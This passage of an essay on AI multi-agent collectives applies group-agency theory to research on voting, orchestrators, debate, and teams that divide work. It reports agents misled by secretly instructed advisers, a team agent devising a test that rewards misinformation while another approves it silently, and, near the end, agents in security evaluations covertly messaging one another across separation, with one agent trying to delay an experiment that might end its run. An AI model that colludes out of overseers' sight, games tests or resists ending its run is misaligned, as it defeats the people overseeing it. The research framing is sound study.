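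List also notes that a company's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, and the impossibility theorems help to show why the two can still differ. By contrast, an AI system's designers only help to cause its attitudes, so no similar theorem connects the system's attitudes to theirs. An AI collective is like the company because what it accepts depends on what its member agents accept and on the software that connects them. If it decides each proposition separately, the theorems apply to it as they do to a court.

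In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might progress from human-level systems to ones more capable than large human organisations. One possibility is that many AI agents form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from their members'. Genewein and colleagues don't predict this. They point out that the members could be copies of a single agent and exchange information very quickly, so one AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee. That would remove one reason for layers of managers, but the executive would still have to decide what the company thinks when the employees disagree.

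### Three agents and a software release

Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release a new version of a program, and the rule is to release it if and only if it has passed both its tests and its security review. Agent 2 thinks the program failed the security review because a comment in the review went unanswered. Agent 3 saw a test fail that had passed when the other two ran it.

| | p: tests pass | q: security review passed | p-and-q: both hold, so release |
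|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the collective adopts every majority view, it has the same problem as the three judges. A fourth agent that writes to customers might see that both checks have passed and announce the new version, while a fifth keeps the old version running because the vote went against release.

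Common designs for AI collectives roughly match the kinds of voice that human groups use. Many collectives have an orchestrator, an AI system that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Its role is like that of Hobbes's single spokesperson. In the example, it would read the three reports and decide all three questions itself.

Other collectives use a majority vote. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2025) describes a simple version, in which one model answers the same question several times and the system picks the most common answer. In more elaborate versions, different agents criticise one another's reasoning over several rounds before the system counts their votes.

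A debate comes closer to Pettit's constructed voice if the agents check new judgments against a shared record. The three agents could then see that their votes are inconsistent, and Agent 3 could run the test again. A debate about a single question, followed by a vote, lacks this check.

Software engineers could also write a short script that releases the program whenever both checks have passed. This is the premise-based rule, and here it would release the program even though two of the three agents think the program shouldn't be released.

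### An orchestrator and its advisers

An orchestrator that avoids contradicting itself can still be easy to mislead. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, using a representative agent that read the opinions of five other agents before giving a final answer. The questions had known answers and covered social stereotypes, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. The researchers varied how many of the five agents, from none to all, were secretly told to argue for a wrong answer.

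With five honest advisers, the representative usually did as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models stayed fairly accurate with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five were misleading, the model Gemma3 12B got fewer than one answer in ten right. Accuracy also fell further when the misleading advisers were more capable or made longer arguments.

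The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, though Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model trained to reason at length. Deferring to a majority is sometimes reasonable, since someone who finds that five honest colleagues all disagree with them should probably reconsider. But the representative often deferred to advisers who were arguing for something false, so a collective with a single spokesperson may in practice be following its majority. If the orchestrator in the release example deferred to the majority on each question separately, it would repeat the majority's contradiction.

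### Votes that change and facts that disappear

The majority answer among AI agents may change when they read one another's reasoning. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents that answer a maths question with 17, 17 and 13. After reading the others' reasoning, one of the agents that answered 17 finds a mistake and switches to 13, which becomes the majority answer. If the system had stopped after the first round, it would have given the wrong answer, 17.

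To see how often agents change their answers, Ruan and colleagues compared two models before and after they read other agents' reasoning.

| Test | Model | Correct before | Correct after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama 3.1-8B | 88% | 96% | 17 of 100 |
| School maths | DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 98% | 1 of 100 |
| Academic subjects | Llama 3.1-8B | 43% | 79% | 64 of 100 |
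| Academic subjects | DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 63% | 1 of 100 |
| Competition maths | Llama 3.1-8B | 3% | 54% | 70 of 90 |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 72% | 10 of 90 |

The weaker model, Llama, often changed its answers, mostly for the better. DeepSeek-R1 rarely did, so majorities may be more stable among stronger models.

Ruan and colleagues propose that a system should wait to answer until an agreement has lasted a set number of rounds. It may give a second answer later, as long as that answer is at least as good as the first. Revising an answer is sensible for someone who wants the best solution to a maths problem, but it is riskier for a group whose members have already started to act on the first answer.

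Debates have a different weakness. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Deliberative Illusion* by tracking what happens to evidence. They used 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 questions based on news stories. They divided each case's background into short facts and labelled as critical those that could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then talked for three rounds, either all together, along a chain, or along a branching tree.

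The table shows the percentage overlap between the critical facts the agents had at the start and those any of them still mentioned in the last round. The ranges cover the three ways of arranging the discussion.

| Model | Moral disputes | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35–47 | 27–32 |
| Gemini 3 | 77–78 | 62–65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77–78 | 70–72 |

The agents' opinions also converged much more than in real online discussions among people. Wan and colleagues found that the agents' final positions still reflected the underlying model's existing leanings, so the agents weren't persuaded by the evidence alone. Agents in such a debate could reach perfectly consistent judgments and still fail Pettit's requirement that an agent's attitudes fit the evidence.

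The figures depend partly on an AI judge, which decided which facts each message contained. They also cover only what agents said in the latest round. A fact that drops out of the conversation may still be in the log, where an agent could find it. Pettit's argument for feedback applies here, since a group can't use a record to correct anything unless some member consults it.

### Teams that divide the work

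Many AI collectives divide a large job among their members instead of asking them all the same question. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of this kind with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as consultants and wrote proposals for clients. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits, and in the case behind it, a real lender had tried to do so through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the false ones tended to attract more readers. The other decided which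 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7 for how well they followed principles published by Anthropic, the model's developer. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. They also refused more requests, but still scored 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

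The newer Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows the teams' average score minus the single agents' score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

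The result doesn't hold for every model. Shen and colleagues found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly found none with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the consultants. In one news run, an agent devised a program test that would reward misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking articles to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the test without mentioning the conflict.

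Much of this looks more like incompleteness than contradiction. Each agent judged its own part of the job, but often none judged whether the whole was acceptable. The party that approved a tax cut and a rise in defence spending, without considering whether to do both, had the same gap in its judgments.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for ways to close such gaps. Their software teams each had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In the sepsis task, the team's program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445.

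The team's two goals were therefore inconsistent, and it had to give up at least one. Teams tended to leave more sepsis cases untreated than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So it was not possible to predict how a team would behave on one task from the underlying model's general ability or from its results on another task.

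Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. One change had the manager write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system. Another made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for checking the finished program and free to alter anyone's code. The table shows estimated gains over an ordinary team, in percentage points, in the share of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after allowing for checks and repairs |
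|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document and lead | 32 | 12 |

For the last column, an AI system read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Controlling for these three things removes most of the single agent's advantage, so the ordinary teams seem to have done badly largely because their members kept to their own tasks. The safety document worked differently, apparently by making each programmer more cautious.

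A document that sets out the team's goals for everyone is a voice in Pettit's sense, but by itself it helped only modestly and unevenly. Neither having programmers review one another's work nor telling each of them that safety was their personal responsibility reliably helped. The best results came from combining the document with a lead who was responsible for checking the work as a whole and had the power to change it. Pettit's suggestion that a committee could compare a group's votes with its record relies on the same division of labour.

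Even with the combination, teams using Claude Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind a single agent on the news task, and the missing checks explained less of the gap. The study covered only Claude models.

### Success and unity

The consultancy teams were good at producing profitable plans even while their members ignored one another's objections, so a collective can do well at a task without having a single set of attitudes. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure unity more directly by testing whether a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

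Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 300 and each agent says 25, for a total of 250. If every agent then goes up by 10, the total is 350, and a group that keeps reacting in unison may swing back and forth. If only five agents had gone up by 10, the total would have been 300. To succeed, the agents need to respond differently from one another.

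Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Many staircases have one light with a switch at each end. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, so the position of one switch says nothing about the light, but the positions of both settle whether it is on. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the total information divides into four parts:

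I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

If the two switches are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, the light's state carries one bit of information, all of it synergistic. If the sources are exact copies of each other, all the information they provide is redundant.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a personality and a background. In the third, they received all of this and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The main tests detected synergy in all three conditions. The evidence is clearer for the groups taken together than for any single group, since only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed one of the tests at the 5 per cent level, no more than one might expect by chance.

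The third condition was the only one in which the agents' guesses, taken three at a time, reliably helped to predict how far off the group would be in the next round. Riedl describes the groups in this condition as integrated and directed towards a goal, but they weren't significantly more successful than the others at finding the number. Across all the groups, synergy didn't predict success unless the agents' guesses also contained redundant information. Riedl takes this redundancy as a sign that the agents were working towards the same goal. Riedl didn't test whether the groups did better than a single agent.

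Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it contains synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They acknowledge that this depends on what one counts as a part, which outcome one predicts and how far ahead one looks. There are also several competing measures of redundancy.

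Synergy, however one measures it, is different from having one mind. It shows that the parts combine to produce something that none of them produces alone, but not that what they produce is coherent. The staircase light depends synergistically on its two switches, but it has no beliefs or goals. A collective of identical copies that always agreed would have only redundant information, even though its judgments might be perfectly consistent.

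Researchers could test this more directly by asking a panel of agents about logically connected propositions, such as those in the release example, and counting how often its majority judgments are inconsistent. The experiments of Ruan and colleagues and of Ko and colleagues used questions with separate answers, so they can't show such inconsistencies. Researchers could set up hundreds of small software projects, show the agents different parts of the evidence, and compare a vote on every proposition with an orchestrator and with a debate that uses a shared record. They could also give the panel's judgments to other agents to act on, because a contradiction matters most when different members follow different parts of it.

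### How AI members differ from human ones

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But suppose a blind spot in the model makes every copy wrong on one question in five, and each copy is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time on the other questions. Each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only about 79 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

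Copies have an advantage in consistency. If they all see the same evidence and reach the same judgments, the majority's judgments match each member's and are consistent if theirs are. Members who are each consistent can produce inconsistent majority judgments only if they disagree, and copies disagree because of random variation or differences in what each has read or been told to do. But those differences also allow a group to know more than one of its members. Riedl and Rosas argue that parts must differ in some way to produce synergy, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a collective built from one model can gain by giving its copies different instructions. Making the members more useful to one another therefore increases the collective's need for some way to reconcile their judgments.

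AI collectives can also keep far more complete records than groups of people do. A computer can store every message, vote and version of a file, so a new member could in principle read the whole history of a decision. But long records are hard to use, because an agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once and may pass on a summary that leaves out a fact another agent needs.

Lastly, developers can train AI members to follow a voice, whereas a company mostly has to rely on wages, loyalty and rules. Developers can also make the same improvement to every copy at once, while a court can't quickly replace all its judges with ones who work better together. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the difference between teams and single agents almost vanished in two settings, although the single agents hardly changed.

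Obedience can cause problems, however. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents learn to follow their instructions closely, and that overstepping them can be dangerous too. The programmers in the sepsis task did their own parts and let others do theirs, as Pettit asks of people who acquiesce, but nobody's part included the safety of the whole program.

### Whether AI agents acquiesce

To acquiesce in Pettit's sense, members must at least foresee that their work will help the group. Some AI collectives clearly don't meet this condition. For example, when a system asks one model the same question five times and counts the answers, the five runs have no information about each other or the vote, so in Pettit's terms they are useful to the group without being members of it.

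Such a system could still be an agent. The robot is an agent even though its sensors and motors don't acquiesce in anything. Pettit introduced acquiescence to explain how people form group agents, not as a condition for agency in general. A machine can also count as a single agent on the causal account of collective agency, whatever its parts aim at. It may be more natural to describe the five runs as parts of one AI system than as a group.

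Collectives whose members know their roles and can refuse are closer to human groups. In Shen and colleagues' study, some agents declined to work on a proposal and others carried on without them. These agents may well act intentionally if that requires only having goals and representations that guide their behaviour, as in the robot's case. But Pettit's argument also relied on people seeing what they do for a group as their own action. An AI agent can produce a justification when asked, but this doesn't show that it sees what it does for a group as its own action.

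*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses a case in which agents seemed to follow a collective that nobody had designed. During security evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another. According to a study by the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed conventions for claiming resources, delegating work and vetoing one another's plans. Some agents became coordinators, and when a coordinator disappeared, others took over its projects.

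Some agents treated what they read on the message board as a reason to act, even when this set back their own tasks. One of them promised to take part in an experiment that might end its own run but would produce information for the others. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It later tried to delay, but decided to keep its promise after another agent reminded it. Other agents disobeyed, so not all of them were following the board automatically.

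This looks like acquiescence, though Grinbaum warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. He concludes that the collective was more than a statistical aggregate but less than a corporate agent, because it had no stable membership and no unified procedure for making decisions. Its members were often ready to follow a voice, but it had several coordinators and no settled way to tell which, if any, spoke for everyone.
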